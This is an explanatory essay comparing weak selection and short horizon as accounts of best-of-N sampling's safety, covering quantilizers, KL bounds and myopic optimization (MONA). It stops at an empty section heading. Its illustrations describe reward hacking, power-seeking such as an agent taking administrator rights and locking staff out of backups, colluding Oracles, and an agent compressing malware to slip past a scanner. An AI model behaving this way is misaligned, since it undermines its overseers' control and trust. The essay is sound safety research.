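# Best-of-N sampling: weak selection or short horizon as the source of its safety

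## Best-of-N sampling and two explanations of its safety

Best-of-N sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without further training. The model writes N answers to the same prompt, an evaluator scores each one, and the user gets the answer with the highest score. Some AI safety researchers regard this as a comparatively safe way to improve a system. They usually compare it with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself to score higher, and with agents, which are models that act step by step and see the result of each action before choosing the next.

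Best-of-N sampling's safety has two competing explanations. One is that it selects only weakly, since picking the best of 16 answers cannot lead far from what the model would have written anyway. The other is that it has a short horizon, since each answer is scored on its own and the procedure doesn't favour an answer for what it makes possible later. If weak selection explains the safety, a developer can apply best-of-16 to tasks that run for weeks, but should be wary of raising N to a million. If the short horizon explains it, the advice is roughly reversed, and the developer should worry more about long tasks than about large N.

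### The procedure

Suppose a programmer asks a language model why her script runs out of memory. The model writes 16 drafts, which differ because it picks each word partly at random. Seven drafts identify the right loop as the cause, five identify the wrong one, and three give no diagnosis because the data is missing. The last gives a fluent, detailed description of a nonexistent bug in a well-known library. A reward model, a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer, scores all 16. The best correct draft gets 0.88, but the one describing the nonexistent bug gets 0.93, so it is the only draft the programmer sees.

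The *base distribution* is the set of probabilities with which the model produces its possible outputs before any selection. In the example, the right loop has a probability of a little under half. The *evaluator* scores the drafts and may be a reward model, a set of tests or a person. The *true value* of a draft is how good it really is, which the evaluator's score only approximates. In the notation of *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026), the procedure draws N responses independently from the model's distribution for a prompt x and returns the response y with the highest score r(x, y). The procedure does not change the model's weights. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the reward model as a reranker, not a training objective.

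Each extra draft helps less than the one before. On average, the evaluator ranks the best of N drafts above a share N/(N+1) of everything the model might have written, which is 50% for one draft, 94% for 16 and 97% for 32. Whether true value rises with the score depends on the evaluator. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) traces the problem to evaluators that are accurate only on the model's typical outputs, and a search for the highest score tends to find atypical ones.

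The invented bug is a small example of *reward hacking*. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on training agents, defines this as achieving a high reward in a way the designer would not want if they understood it. The model need not intend to deceive. It sometimes makes things up and states them confidently, and the selection step happened to pick one of those responses.

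The other risk is *power-seeking*, which means moving towards states that keep more options or resources available for many possible goals. For example, an agent asked to fix one script might first give itself administrator rights on every machine in the office. Extra access helps with nearly any task, so many researchers expect capable systems to acquire it unless something prevents them. A reward hack may only waste a few hours of work, but power-seeking could leave people unable to correct the system at all, so a method that is safe against reward hacking is not necessarily safe against power-seeking.

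### Selection and control

The idea that best-of-N is a different kind of process from an agent owes much to Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019). Demski argued that using the word "optimizer" for two kinds of process confuses people.

A *selection* process tries options, gets feedback on how good each one is, and outputs a single choice. Demski's standard case is simulated annealing, an algorithm that proposes a series of candidate solutions and keeps improving on them. It can try any option, trying one does not change how good the others are, and only the final output matters. A *control* process gets one attempt. A heat-seeking missile flies only one path, so the alternatives it outperforms are hypothetical. Each turn affects both how well it does and which turns remain possible.

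Best-of-N is clearly selection, not control. It is close to what Demski calls the most basic form of selection, a filter that accepts some elements and rejects others. He notes that a filter has limited power because it allows only one iteration. The 15 rejected drafts have no effect. A language-model agent falls on the control side because its actions have lasting effects, so a file it deletes at step 3 is gone at step 4.

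Reinforcement learning is harder to classify as selection or control. Its founders intended it for control, where a system learns while it acts and every outcome counts. But as Demski points out, developers now often run it offline to produce an effective agent, and only the finished agent matters. The training is then selection, and it produces a controller. A controller can also use selection. A chess program has to play one game well, which is control, but it chooses each move by searching through thousands of candidates.

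At the end of the post, Demski was unsure whether he had sorted systems into two types or only described two ways of analysing them. This doubt matters in practice. Suppose the programmer gives the whole job to an agent, runs it 16 times in separate copies of her computer, and keeps the run after which the most tests pass. From the outside, this is best-of-16, a plain filter. Within each run, however, the agent takes actions that change what it can do next. Calling the arrangement "selection" therefore doesn't establish whether it is safe, and it is better to ask which property of selection was supposed to make it safe.

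### Weak selection

In the discussion under Buck Shlegeris's *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"* (2022), a commenter writing as davidad claimed that filtering finished outputs is safer than reinforcement learning from human feedback. Erik Jenner replied that filtering may only look safer because nobody filters hard enough, which is a skeptical version of the weak-selection explanation.

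The weak-selection explanation rests on the fact that best-of-N cannot make any output more than N times as likely as it was in the base distribution. The selection therefore amounts to at most log₂ N bits, or four bits for 16 drafts. Suppose that once in ten million answers the model would write a message skilfully designed to talk the reader into giving the model more access. Even if the evaluator scores that message above everything else, best-of-16 will return it less than twice in a million answers, whereas a search through all possible answers would return it every time. The argument is attractive because it assumes so little about the evaluator, which can be badly wrong in ways nobody has noticed without affecting the limit.

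The same reasoning underlies the *quantilizer*, Jessica Taylor's proposed decision rule, which picks at random from the top fraction of a base distribution. According to *New paper* (2015), a summary of her work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% has an expected harm at most ten times that of following the base distribution directly. MIRI also applied the idea to power-seeking. If seizing resources is very unusual under the base distribution, a quantilizer will be less likely to do it, even where doing it would score well.

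The weak-selection explanation holds only if N is small and the base model is very unlikely to produce dangerous outputs. If 1% of a model's drafts are harmful and the evaluator ranks them highest, best-of-16 returns a harmful one about 15% of the time, and best-of-1,000 does so almost always. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) describes how a similar problem can occur even with a safety filter. If a few unsafe responses pass the filter, choosing the highest-scoring response can make it likely that one of them is selected.

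### Short horizon

The rival explanation, which does not depend on N, starts from the observation that many of the worst behaviours benefit an agent only later. Administrator rights, for example, are useful only for what the agent can do after acquiring them. If the process that shapes a system's behaviour gives no credit for what happens afterwards, it does not favour acquiring them, however hard it optimizes.

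Farquhar and colleagues built an example that shows the mechanism. A model first writes tests for a programming problem, then writes code that is graded by those tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the test-writing step with the reward from the code-writing step, so the model learns to write tests that are correct but trivially easy to pass. If each step is trained only on its own reward, writing easy tests brings no benefit. They also prove more generally that an agent trained in this second way has an incentive to control its present state and reward, but not later ones.

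A single best-of-N answer is like such a step. The evaluator scores it, the episode ends, and no later score counts toward it. "Short horizon" has several meanings, and here it means only that the scoring ignores whatever happens after the answer. The answer itself can still contain a ten-year plan. A short horizon also does nothing against a hack that succeeds in one step, such as the invented library bug. Farquhar and colleagues concede that their own method has the same limitation, because the model can still hard-code the expected test results on the second step.

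### Why the record of best-of-N cannot decide

Best-of-N sampling ordinarily combines weak selection with a short horizon, because N is small and the evaluator scores single answers. More examples of it behaving well in ordinary use therefore can't show which property explains its safety. Comparing it with an agent trained by reinforcement learning doesn't help much either, because the two methods differ in both properties. They usually differ in other ways too, such as how well-behaved the underlying model was and whether the method altered its weights, and each of these differences has been proposed as a separate explanation.

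One property can be present without the other, and an older proposal treated them separately. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) considered an "Oracle", an AI that can only answer questions, and assumed the worst about its intelligence and aims. One of their designs lets it choose only from a short list of answers that people have good grounds to think safe. They added a requirement they called crucial: the Oracle's reward must depend on its next answer alone. Otherwise it might give a series of answers that are harmless individually but dangerous in combination. In their example, a question has 1,024 possible answers, or ten bits, but people trust messages only up to five bits. If people ask two Oracles for five bits each, the two can collude on a ten-bit message that nobody has judged safe, unless the first Oracle's reward is settled before the second one starts.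 A short list is not quite the same as weak selection, since the Oracle still optimizes as hard as it can within the list. But the example shows that limiting each output and limiting the horizon prevent different problems, and that the first limit can fail without the second.

If a property *accounts for* the safety of best-of-N, changing it should make the method more or less safe. To test this, researchers can hold the model and evaluator fixed, vary the strength of selection without changing the horizon, and measure whether reward hacking or power-seeking increases. They can then vary the horizon without changing the strength of selection. Combining weak or strong selection with a short or long horizon gives four cases, and the two explanations lead to different predictions about them.

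| Arrangement | Selection | Horizon | Risk if weak selection accounts for safety | Risk if the short horizon accounts for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 on single answers | Weak | Short | Low | Low |
| Exhaustive search or heavy training on single answers | Strong | Short | High | Low |
| Best-of-16 on whole agent runs, scored by outcome | Weak | Long | Low | High |
| Reinforcement learning on long-run outcomes | Strong | Long | High | High |

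The top and bottom rows are the familiar comparison, and their results should be the same under both explanations of safety, so only the middle rows can distinguish between them. In the programmer's case, the second row would mean searching millions of possible explanations for the one the reward model scores highest. The third would mean doing the 16 complete runs, each on its own copy of her computer, where a run that weakened the tests early on could be selected because of what that made possible later.

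The answer may differ between the two risks. The invented bug suggests that reward hacking can grow with selection alone, while power-seeking seems more likely to depend on the horizon, because its benefits come late. Either weak selection or a short horizon might also be enough for safety by itself. In that case, both middle rows would be safe, only the bottom row would be dangerous, and the safety of best-of-N would have no single explanation.

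Existing experiments cover part of the table. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used only single answers and varied the strength of selection, taking best-of-N as far as 60,000 drafts and running reinforcement learning against the same kind of evaluator. This compares the first two rows. It also shows that reinforcement learning can belong in more than one row, since it combines strong selection with a short horizon when the reward covers a single answer. Farquhar and colleagues used reinforcement learning throughout and changed only how far back rewards were passed to earlier actions, which compares the second row with the fourth. Neither experiment includes best-of-16 on whole agent runs. A common variant, in which an agent uses best-of-16 to choose every action, fits none of the rows because selection that is weak at each step can build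 up over a long run.

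## How much optimization best-of-N applies

Best-of-16 can make an output at most 16 times more likely, an increase of four bits, and only the highest-scoring outputs reach that maximum. The average effect is about 2.6 bits. Researchers use both numbers to measure selection pressure, but only the maximum limits how much more likely a very unlikely output can become.

### The distribution after selection

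Suppose that no two outputs get exactly the same score. Let F(y) be the probability that a fresh draft from the model scores no higher than y, so that a draft with F = 0.9 beats 90% of what the model might have written. The quantile F of a single random draft is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of N drafts has a quantile below t only if all N drafts do, which happens with probability tᴺ. Differentiating gives a density of N·tᴺ⁻¹, compared with 1 for a single draft. Best-of-N therefore multiplies the base probability of each output by

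N · F(y)ᴺ⁻¹

*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) proves the same ratio for very general output spaces. With 16 drafts, the ratio is 16 for the highest-scoring output the model could write and about 1/2,048 for a median one. The ratio equals 1 at F = 0.83, so outputs in the top 17% become more likely and the rest less likely. With 1,000 drafts, only the top 0.7% become more likely.

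This formula uses only the ranking of the evaluator's scores. In the programmer's example, the draft about the nonexistent bug won with 0.93 against 0.88. If the reward model had given it 93, best-of-16 would return it just as often. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) makes this point by describing best-of-N as an exponential tilt on log F. An exponential tilt multiplies each probability by the exponential of some quantity, then rescales the results to sum to one.

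Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually includes a penalty for moving away from the base distribution. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) explains that the ideal solution under this penalty is also an exponential tilt, but on the raw score. It multiplies the probability of y by exp(r(x, y)/β), where a larger β means a stronger penalty. (In the paper, β is the inverse of the β used here.) Under this rule, a score of 93 instead of 0.93 would make a large difference.

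### The average shift

KL divergence is the usual measure of the average shift. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an output's new probability to its old one, averaged over outputs drawn from the new distribution. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A method that doubled the probability of every output it returned would have a KL divergence of log 2, or about 0.69 nats.

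For best-of-N, the logarithm of the ratio is log N + (N−1) log F. The average of log F for the winning draft is the integral of N·tᴺ⁻¹ log t from 0 to 1, which equals −1/N. Substituting this gives

KL = log N − (N−1)/N

The result is 1.8 nats for N = 16, 5.9 for N = 1,000 and 10.0 for N = 60,000, the most drafts Gao and colleagues used. The subtracted term is close to 1 for all but the smallest N. It arises because the winning draft usually falls a little short of the top quantile, where the full factor of N applies.

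Once N is large, doubling it adds only about 0.69 nats, and reaching 20 nats would take about 1.3 billion drafts. In this sense best-of-N is a weak optimizer, and it uses a lot of compute. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post on building cautious agents out of language models, notes that the gain in bits grows with the logarithm of the number of samples, while the compute grows in proportion to the number itself. A thousand drafts give about ten bits and a million give about twenty. But the weakness comes from the compute budget, not the method, since the logarithm grows slowly but is not constant, as Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*.

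### Why the formula is only an upper bound

In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is in general only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which the evaluator prefers. Best-of-N returns the worse output only if every draw produces it, which has probability 1/2ᴺ. At most, selection can return the better output every time, which doubles its probability, so the true KL divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats. The formula gives 5.9 nats at N = 1,000 and keeps rising as N grows.

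The derivation fails because it assigns each output a single point on the quantile scale, while an output with substantial probability covers an interval. Its exact probability under best-of-N is F(y)ᴺ − F⁻(y)ᴺ, where F⁻(y) is the probability that a fresh draft scores strictly lower. Dividing by the base probability gives the average of N·tᴺ⁻¹ over that interval. All copies of an answer share this ratio, so it varies less than in the continuous case, and the KL divergence is lower.

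The formula's error is tiny for long answers. Beirami and colleagues show that it overstates the divergence by at most 2N(N−1)δ, where δ is the probability of the model's most likely output. If no output has a probability above one in a million, the error for best-of-16 is less than 0.0005 nats. The error can be large for short factual answers. With Google's Gemma 9B model and the prompt "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already well above the true value at about 20 samples.

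In another of their examples, which bears more directly on safety, a model has five possible outputs, and the one the evaluator scores highest has a probability of only 1 in 10,000. The other four are equally likely. At N = 100, the true divergence is about 1.4 nats, because the samples rarely include the rare output and selection almost always returns the best of the other four. As N approaches 10,000, the rare output appears more often among the samples, and the divergence climbs towards 9.2 nats. Someone who measured the divergence at N = 50 and again at N = 100 would see almost no change and might wrongly conclude that further sampling was harmless.

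The formula gives an upper bound on how far best-of-N moves from the base distribution, so experiments that use it, including those of Gao and colleagues, can overstate that distance but not understate it.

### The probability cap

Best-of-N can return an output only if at least one of the N draws produced it. The chance of that is at most N times the chance that a single draw produces it, so best-of-N can make any individual output at most N times as likely.

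The same argument covers any class of outputs, such as all drafts that ask the reader for a password. It holds even if the draws are not independent, some scores are tied, or an attacker designed the evaluator. The protection weakens as N grows. If a model writes a particular exploit once in a million drafts, best-of-60,000 can return it about 6% of the time.

Best-of-N selection raises the probability of each output at most N-fold. If no output has negative harm, selection therefore raises expected harm at most N-fold too.

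Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, apply the cap to the evaluator's mistakes. Suppose the evaluator picks the wrong winner in 1% of comparisons between two ordinary drafts. If one of the two drafts comes from best-of-16, the error rate can rise to at most 16%. At N = 100 the bound reaches 100% and no longer rules anything out. The bound describes the worst case, and measured overoptimization may be much milder. Sriraman and Block also prove that, with N chosen well, no other method of drawing and scoring samples has a substantially better worst-case guarantee on how often its output is truly better than an ordinary draft.

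The proof of the cap doesn't depend on what counts as an output. Wahi notes that in agentic tasks an output can be a full record of the agent's interaction with its environment. If the programmer keeps the best of 16 complete agent runs, a run that weakens the tests early on is at most 16 times as likely as it would be without selection.

### Quantilizers and Taylor's theorem

Taylor designed the quantilizer around the same kind of cap. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, defines it precisely. The quantilizer starts with a base distribution over actions, such as the actions human demonstrators take. It ranks the actions by score and keeps the top fraction q, measured by probability, with the remaining actions in their original proportions. An action on the boundary keeps only as much of its probability as fits. With q = 1, the quantilizer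 imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it always picks the highest-scoring action that the base distribution could produce.

Discarding the rest divides the probability of each remaining action by q, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely. Taylor's bound on expected harm follows in the same way as the best-of-N bound.

Carey restates the bound with explicit assumptions. True performance is the score plus a hidden term for everything the designer left out. Carey assumes that this term is never positive, so omissions can only make things worse, and that it subtracts at most k on average under the base distribution. The quantilizer's expected true performance is then at least its expected score minus k/q. If the programmer's ordinary drafts lose 0.01 points on average to faults that the reward model misses, a quantilizer with q = 1/16 loses at most 0.16 points on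 average.

Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same worst-case loss has a higher expected score. In the proof, an adversary chooses the hidden costs, which can average no more than k under the base distribution. If the most a strategy raises any action's probability is a factor of 1/q, the adversary can put the entire cost on that action, and the strategy's expected loss is k/q, the same as the quantilizer's worst case. Among all strategies that raise no probability by more than 1/q, the quantilizer has the highest expected score because it gives the top-ranked actions as much probability as that limit allows. If a strategy ever takes an action that the base distribution never takes, its worst-case loss is unbounded, because the adversary can make that action as costly as it likes.

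A commenter on *explained simply quantilizers*, an introductory forum post, considers this theorem a more important part of Taylor's work than the general idea of staying close to a safe policy. The theorem applies when a designer has a policy known to be safe and knows nothing else about what could go wrong. A designer who knows more, for example that deleting backups is always bad, can use that knowledge to do better.

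The assumption that the hidden term is never positive can be relaxed, but the term still needs a fixed upper limit. Without one, the base distribution could have a good average because a few very beneficial actions offset some very harmful ones, and a quantilizer might keep the harmful actions and discard the beneficial ones. Carey proves that if the hidden term has no limit in either direction, only exact imitation of the base distribution has any guarantee. If it has a lower limit but no upper one, the best guarantee always comes from either pure imitation or pure optimization.

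Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, though the real goal was to keep moving without falling. In all three, agents trained by reinforcement learning scored high but performed badly at the real goal, and quantilizers performed better. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only task that met the theorem's assumption about the hidden term. The theorem was therefore a poor guide to where quantilizing would help in practice, perhaps partly because Carey's quantilizers were neural networks that only approximated the ideal rule.

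### Best-of-N and the 1/N-quantilizer

The same reader of *explained simply quantilizers* describes best-of-N as simpler than a quantilizer and almost as good. The natural comparison is with a quantilizer that keeps the top 1/N, since both methods then have a cap of N and the same worst-case bound on harm.

However, they spread probability differently. The quantilizer multiplies the probability of every draft in the top 1/N by N and never returns anything else. Best-of-N approaches a factor of N only at the very top, and with 16 drafts it returns something from outside the top sixteenth about 36% of the time. The quantilizer's output therefore beats an ordinary draft more often, but its KL divergence is also higher. For continuous scores, Beirami and colleagues' formulas give the following values.

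| N | Cap for both | KL, best-of-N | KL, 1/N-quantilizer | Win rate, best-of-N | Win rate, 1/N-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 times | 1.8 nats | 2.8 nats | 94.1% | 96.9% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 times | 5.9 nats | 6.9 nats | 99.90% | 99.95% |
| 60,000 | 60,000 times | 10.0 nats | 11.0 nats | 99.998% | 99.999% |

If the two methods have equal KL divergence instead of equal caps, the ranking reverses. A quantilizer with the same KL divergence as best-of-16 keeps the top 16% and wins 92.0% of comparisons against the base model, while best-of-16 wins 94.1%. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) describes best-of-N as Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other method with the same KL divergence wins more often against the base model.

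Best-of-N is very close to optimal, but not exactly optimal. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) derives the exact optimum, which is an exponential tilt on F instead of on log F. At the same divergence as best-of-16, the exact optimum wins 94.13% of comparisons, compared with 94.12% for best-of-16.

The result also depends on measuring success by win rate. If success means the average raw score, best-of-N can fall well short of the optimum when N is small. In one example in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), it comes close only at around 50 samples. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that best-of-N and reinforcement learning with a KL limit become equivalent for very long outputs, but N must grow exponentially with length. A shift of 0.1 nats per token over 500 tokens would require about 5 × 10²¹ samples, so this equivalence has little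 bearing on ordinary use.

These optimality results all count wins by the evaluator's own ranking, so they don't measure safety. When the evaluator is wrong, a more efficient method is also better at selecting outputs that the evaluator wrongly ranks highly. The quantilizer that matches best-of-16 in KL divergence has a cap of 6.3, compared with 16 for best-of-16, so a developer who prefers best-of-16 for its win rate accepts a worst-case harm about two and a half times as high.

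One can also draw more samples without raising the cap. Sriraman and Block propose drawing N drafts and returning one at random from the top N/M, rounded up. With 1,000 drafts and M = 16, the procedure picks at random from the best 63. The cap stays at 16 however many drafts the model writes, and extra drafts only make the procedure a more accurate quantilizer. Under ordinary best-of-N, going from 16 drafts to 1,000 would raise the cap more than sixtyfold.

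### Why a small KL divergence is not enough

A method with a small KL divergence from the base distribution seems safe for the same reason as best-of-N, but it need not have a cap at all. Suppose an exploit has a base probability of 10⁻¹². Consider a policy, meaning any rule that assigns probabilities to outputs, which returns the exploit with probability p and otherwise behaves like the base model. Its KL divergence is very nearly

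p log(p/10⁻¹²) + (1−p) log(1−p)

A policy that returns the exploit about 23% of the time is 5.9 nats from the base model by KL divergence, the usual measure, which is the same distance as best-of-1,000. But best-of-1,000 returns the exploit with probability at most 10⁻⁹, so the first policy is over 200 million times as likely to produce it. Even at 1.8 nats, the divergence of best-of-16, a policy could return the exploit more than 7% of the time.

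KL divergence permits this because it averages the logarithms of probability ratios. Making the exploit hundreds of billions of times as likely adds only about 26 nats when the exploit appears, and the average over all outputs can stay small if the policy otherwise behaves normally. Making the exploit rarer in the base model helps only a little, since its possible share of the outputs falls roughly in inverse proportion to the logarithm of its rarity. Under a cap on the probability ratio, its possible share falls in direct proportion to its base probability.

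A lemma that Sriraman and Block use shows that a policy's KL divergence from the base model implies little about how much more likely it can make any one response. The lemma limits the total probability a policy can place on responses it makes more than M times as likely as the base model does. For a policy at 5.9 nats, the limit is 100% when M is 1,000, which excludes nothing, and still 46% when M is one million. Best-of-1,000 makes no response more than 1,000 times as likely, but its KL divergence alone would not establish this.

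The 23% policy is the exact optimum for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty when the exploit scores about 26.4β above all other outputs and the others tie. Best-of-1,000 with the same evaluator uses only the ranking, so the size of the exploit's lead doesn't affect how often it appears. This somewhat supports davidad's view that filtering finished outputs is safer than reinforcement learning from human feedback, even when both methods have the same KL divergence from the base model.

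The support is limited because a real training run might never encounter an output with probability 10⁻¹². Wahi distinguishes the policies a method can represent from those a particular optimizer will find, and the example is only about the former. The example still affects how to interpret experiments that compare best-of-N with reinforcement learning at equal KL divergence. These comparisons equalize the average shift but leave the caps different, so they provide little evidence about very rare and very harmful outputs.

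### What the guarantee assumes

The cap is relative to the distribution that the drafts come from, which includes the effects of any fine-tuning and of the prompt. If a new prompt makes an exploit 100 times as likely, best-of-16 with that prompt can make it up to 1,600 times as likely as in a single draft from the old prompt. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* discusses a prompt that asks the model to write as an extremely capable person. The prompt improves the drafts before any selection, but it also makes harmful ones more likely.

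The guarantee also requires the base distribution's expected harm to be small, since the cap gives little help against exploits that are already common. Wahi makes the related point that a small movement away from the base model can concentrate probability on an exploit that is already nearby. We can only partly establish by sampling whether real base models are safe enough. If three million drafts contained no exploits, we could conclude with 95% confidence that the probability of an exploit in each draft is below about one in a million. Best-of-1,000 could still return an exploit once in a thousand answers.

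The bound applies to one selection at a time. When each choice affects the next, the factor of N can apply again at every step. MIRI notes Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

N has to stay small, which limits the method's usefulness because rare good outputs stay unlikely along with rare bad ones. If only one draft in a billion would solve a hard chemistry problem, best-of-1,000 has at most a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. With enough drafts to find it reliably, selection could also find harmful outputs that are similarly rare. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that quantilizing a language model makes it more dangerous to the extent that it makes it more powerful. A reply under the post objects that quantilizers were meant to be safer than systems that optimize without any base distribution, in cases where the base is safe and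 the task needs only light filtering. It says they were never meant to make a generative model safer than it already is.

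## What a short horizon means and what it prevents

The probability cap holds whatever the evaluator rewards, but it loosens as N grows. A short horizon would protect at any N, because it changes what selection favours without changing how strong the selection is. How much it protects depends on what "short horizon" means. AI safety researchers usually call the idea *myopia*, and they have used that word for at least four different properties.

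### Four properties called myopia

*Defining Myopia* (Demski, 2019) begins by correcting his earlier post "Partial Agency", which had conflated myopia with the use of separate episodes. An episode is a stretch of activity that ends in a reset. If nothing carries over from one episode to the next, a strategy that spans several episodes has no benefit, so training doesn't favor one. But a system can also be myopic without episodes. For example, a model might forecast road traffic every day and remember every past day. Its developers want each forecast to be as accurate as possible. They don't want it to publish a poor forecast today, even if drivers' reactions to it would make next week's traffic easier to predict.

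Demski gives each decision its own set of weights, where f(n, i) is how much the nth decision should value the ith reward. Under absolute myopia, f(n, i) is 1 when i = n and 0 otherwise, so each decision counts only the next reward. Under episodic myopia, it is 1 whenever n and i belong to the same episode. He calls an objective myopic if different decisions weigh the same reward differently. Under absolute myopia, for example, decision 5 gives no weight to reward 6, which is the only reward that decision 6 counts. Such a system stays myopic only if its decisions don't cooperate for mutual gain, since they would then end up serving a common long-run goal. The two Oracles in Armstrong and O'Rourke's example fail in this way when they collude on a ten-bit message.

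Even a perfectly myopic system, which counts only the next reward, can choose predictions for their influence, because a prediction that makes itself true earns its high score immediately. In a reply, Evan Hubinger said that a safe system would need an objective defined only over its outputs, not their consequences. Demski answered that anyone can turn a goal about the world into a goal about outputs by scoring each output on its expected results. Hubinger then specified that he meant a function of the output computed without considering its consequences. The evaluator in best-of-N is a function of the output, but Demski's point means that this tells us very little about safety until we know how the evaluator arrives at its score.

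Another reader complained that the post never gave a short definition of myopia. Demski replied that he thought every definition so far, including his own, was too hasty, and that he used the word to point at a cluster of ideas. For best-of-N, four properties in that cluster need separate names.

| Property | What it requires | Does best-of-N have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted scoring | The score ignores an output's later effects | Depends on the evaluator |
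| One-step episodes | The system produces one output, receives a score and stops | Yes, for single answers |
| No optimization across episodes | The result of one episode never counts towards the score in another | Yes, if nothing carries over between prompts |
| Short-sighted reasoning | The model itself gives no thought to the future | No |

### Which of them best-of-N has

When the N candidates are single answers, each episode lasts one step. Best-of-N sampling also doesn't optimize across episodes. It picks the winner for Monday's prompt without using Tuesday's scores. Because it doesn't change the model's weights, Monday's winner can't affect Tuesday's candidates unless someone pastes it into Tuesday's prompt or trains the model on it.

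Whether the scoring accounts for a response's later effects depends on the evaluator. A reward model receives only the text, so it can't observe those effects. But it may have learned to predict them, since the people whose preferences it was trained on probably liked advice that they expected to work.

Best-of-N sampling does not limit how far ahead the base model reasons. If the model reasons about the future while it writes, best-of-16 returns one of 16 drafts produced with that reasoning.

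These differences matter most when the outputs are plans. Suppose the programmer's employer wants a five-year plan for keeping its software running. The model writes 16 plans, and an evaluator forecasts the hours of downtime under each and keeps the plan with the fewest. This is ordinary best-of-16, with a one-step episode and no optimization across episodes. One plan starts by making the AI an administrator on every machine and locking the staff out of the backups, because staff mistakes cause most of the outages. If the evaluator forecasts accurately and counts only downtime, that plan could well win because of the power it gives the AI. Selection would then favour power-seeking over a five-year horizon, although the procedure took a single step.

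Some protection remains, because best-of-16 still can't make the plan more than 16 times as likely, and somebody has to read the plan and decide to carry it out. The evaluator also makes its forecast before anything happens, so only the effects it foresees can raise the plan's score. A trick that the evaluator doesn't understand doesn't raise the score, even if it would make the plan succeed. A one-step episode is therefore not enough for a short horizon in any useful sense. It also matters whether consequences affect the score, and whether they do so through somebody's understanding of the plan or through observation of the results.

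Training a model on such plans would add the risk that it develops goals that reach beyond the training episode. Carlsmith (2023) argues in *Scheming AIs* that training models to pursue long-term goals makes this more likely, even when the training episodes are short. Best-of-N can't instil such goals by itself because it doesn't train the model, but it will pass on outputs from a model that already has them.

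### The argument for MONA

MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) is the most developed argument that a short horizon prevents a specific problem. Farquhar and colleagues divide reward hacks into two classes. In a *single-step* hack, one undesired action earns a high reward. In a *multi-step* hack, an undesired strategy earns a high total reward over several steps, at least two of which are needed together and are not enough alone. A step ends when the environment returns a reward or a response that the agent could react to, so a 5,000-word answer is one step, and so is a single terminal command.

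The MONA paper describes multi-step hacks as much harder to catch than single-step ones. There are more possible sequences than single actions, early steps can undermine the evaluation of later ones, and a long sequence can lead into situations that no human has seen before. MONA aims to remove the incentive for these hacks without requiring anyone to recognize them.

The argument starts from the way ordinary reinforcement learning rewards preparation. At step i, in state sᵢ, the agent learns to choose the action aᵢ that maximizes

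r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γ·r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ²·r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …]

Here r is the reward, E is an average over what may happen next, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The bracketed term can make a set-up step worthwhile even if it earns no immediate reward. Myopic optimization sets γ to zero, so only r(sᵢ, aᵢ) remains and later gains no longer reinforce earlier steps.

An agent trained like this would be useless for many tasks, since opening the right file, for instance, earns nothing by itself. Some foresight has to come from elsewhere, and in MONA it comes from an overseer. The agent maximizes

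rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer may think for a long time, ask the agent for an explanation or consult other models, but must not look at what the action actually leads to. The agent then learns long-term strategies only to the extent that the overseer can see the point of each step.

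The remaining premise is that preparation for a hack won't look better to the overseer than honest work does. This is an empirical claim, and the argument depends mostly on it. In the interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (Filan, 2025), Lindner, who helped develop MONA, said that the set-up steps usually look strange for the task. An overseer who doesn't know that a hack is under way will still tend to score them slightly below a sensible step, and Lindner thinks this small difference is enough when nothing else rewards the set-up steps.

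Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent whose job is to make money using a computer. The agent discovers that it can send malicious software by email, but a scanner catches the software. If developers train the agent against the scanner with ordinary reinforcement learning, it may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compressing the code brings no extra approval, even if the overseer has never thought about compression.

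One drawback of the method is that the overseer will also withhold approval from good steps that nobody understands. The standard example is move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Experts at first took the move for a blunder. Filan, who follows computer Go, doubted that the example was so clear, because the commentators found the move odd but didn't dismiss it after studying it. Lindner still expects myopic agents to exceed human ability, because people can often recognize a good research proposal that they couldn't have written.

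### The theorem on control incentives

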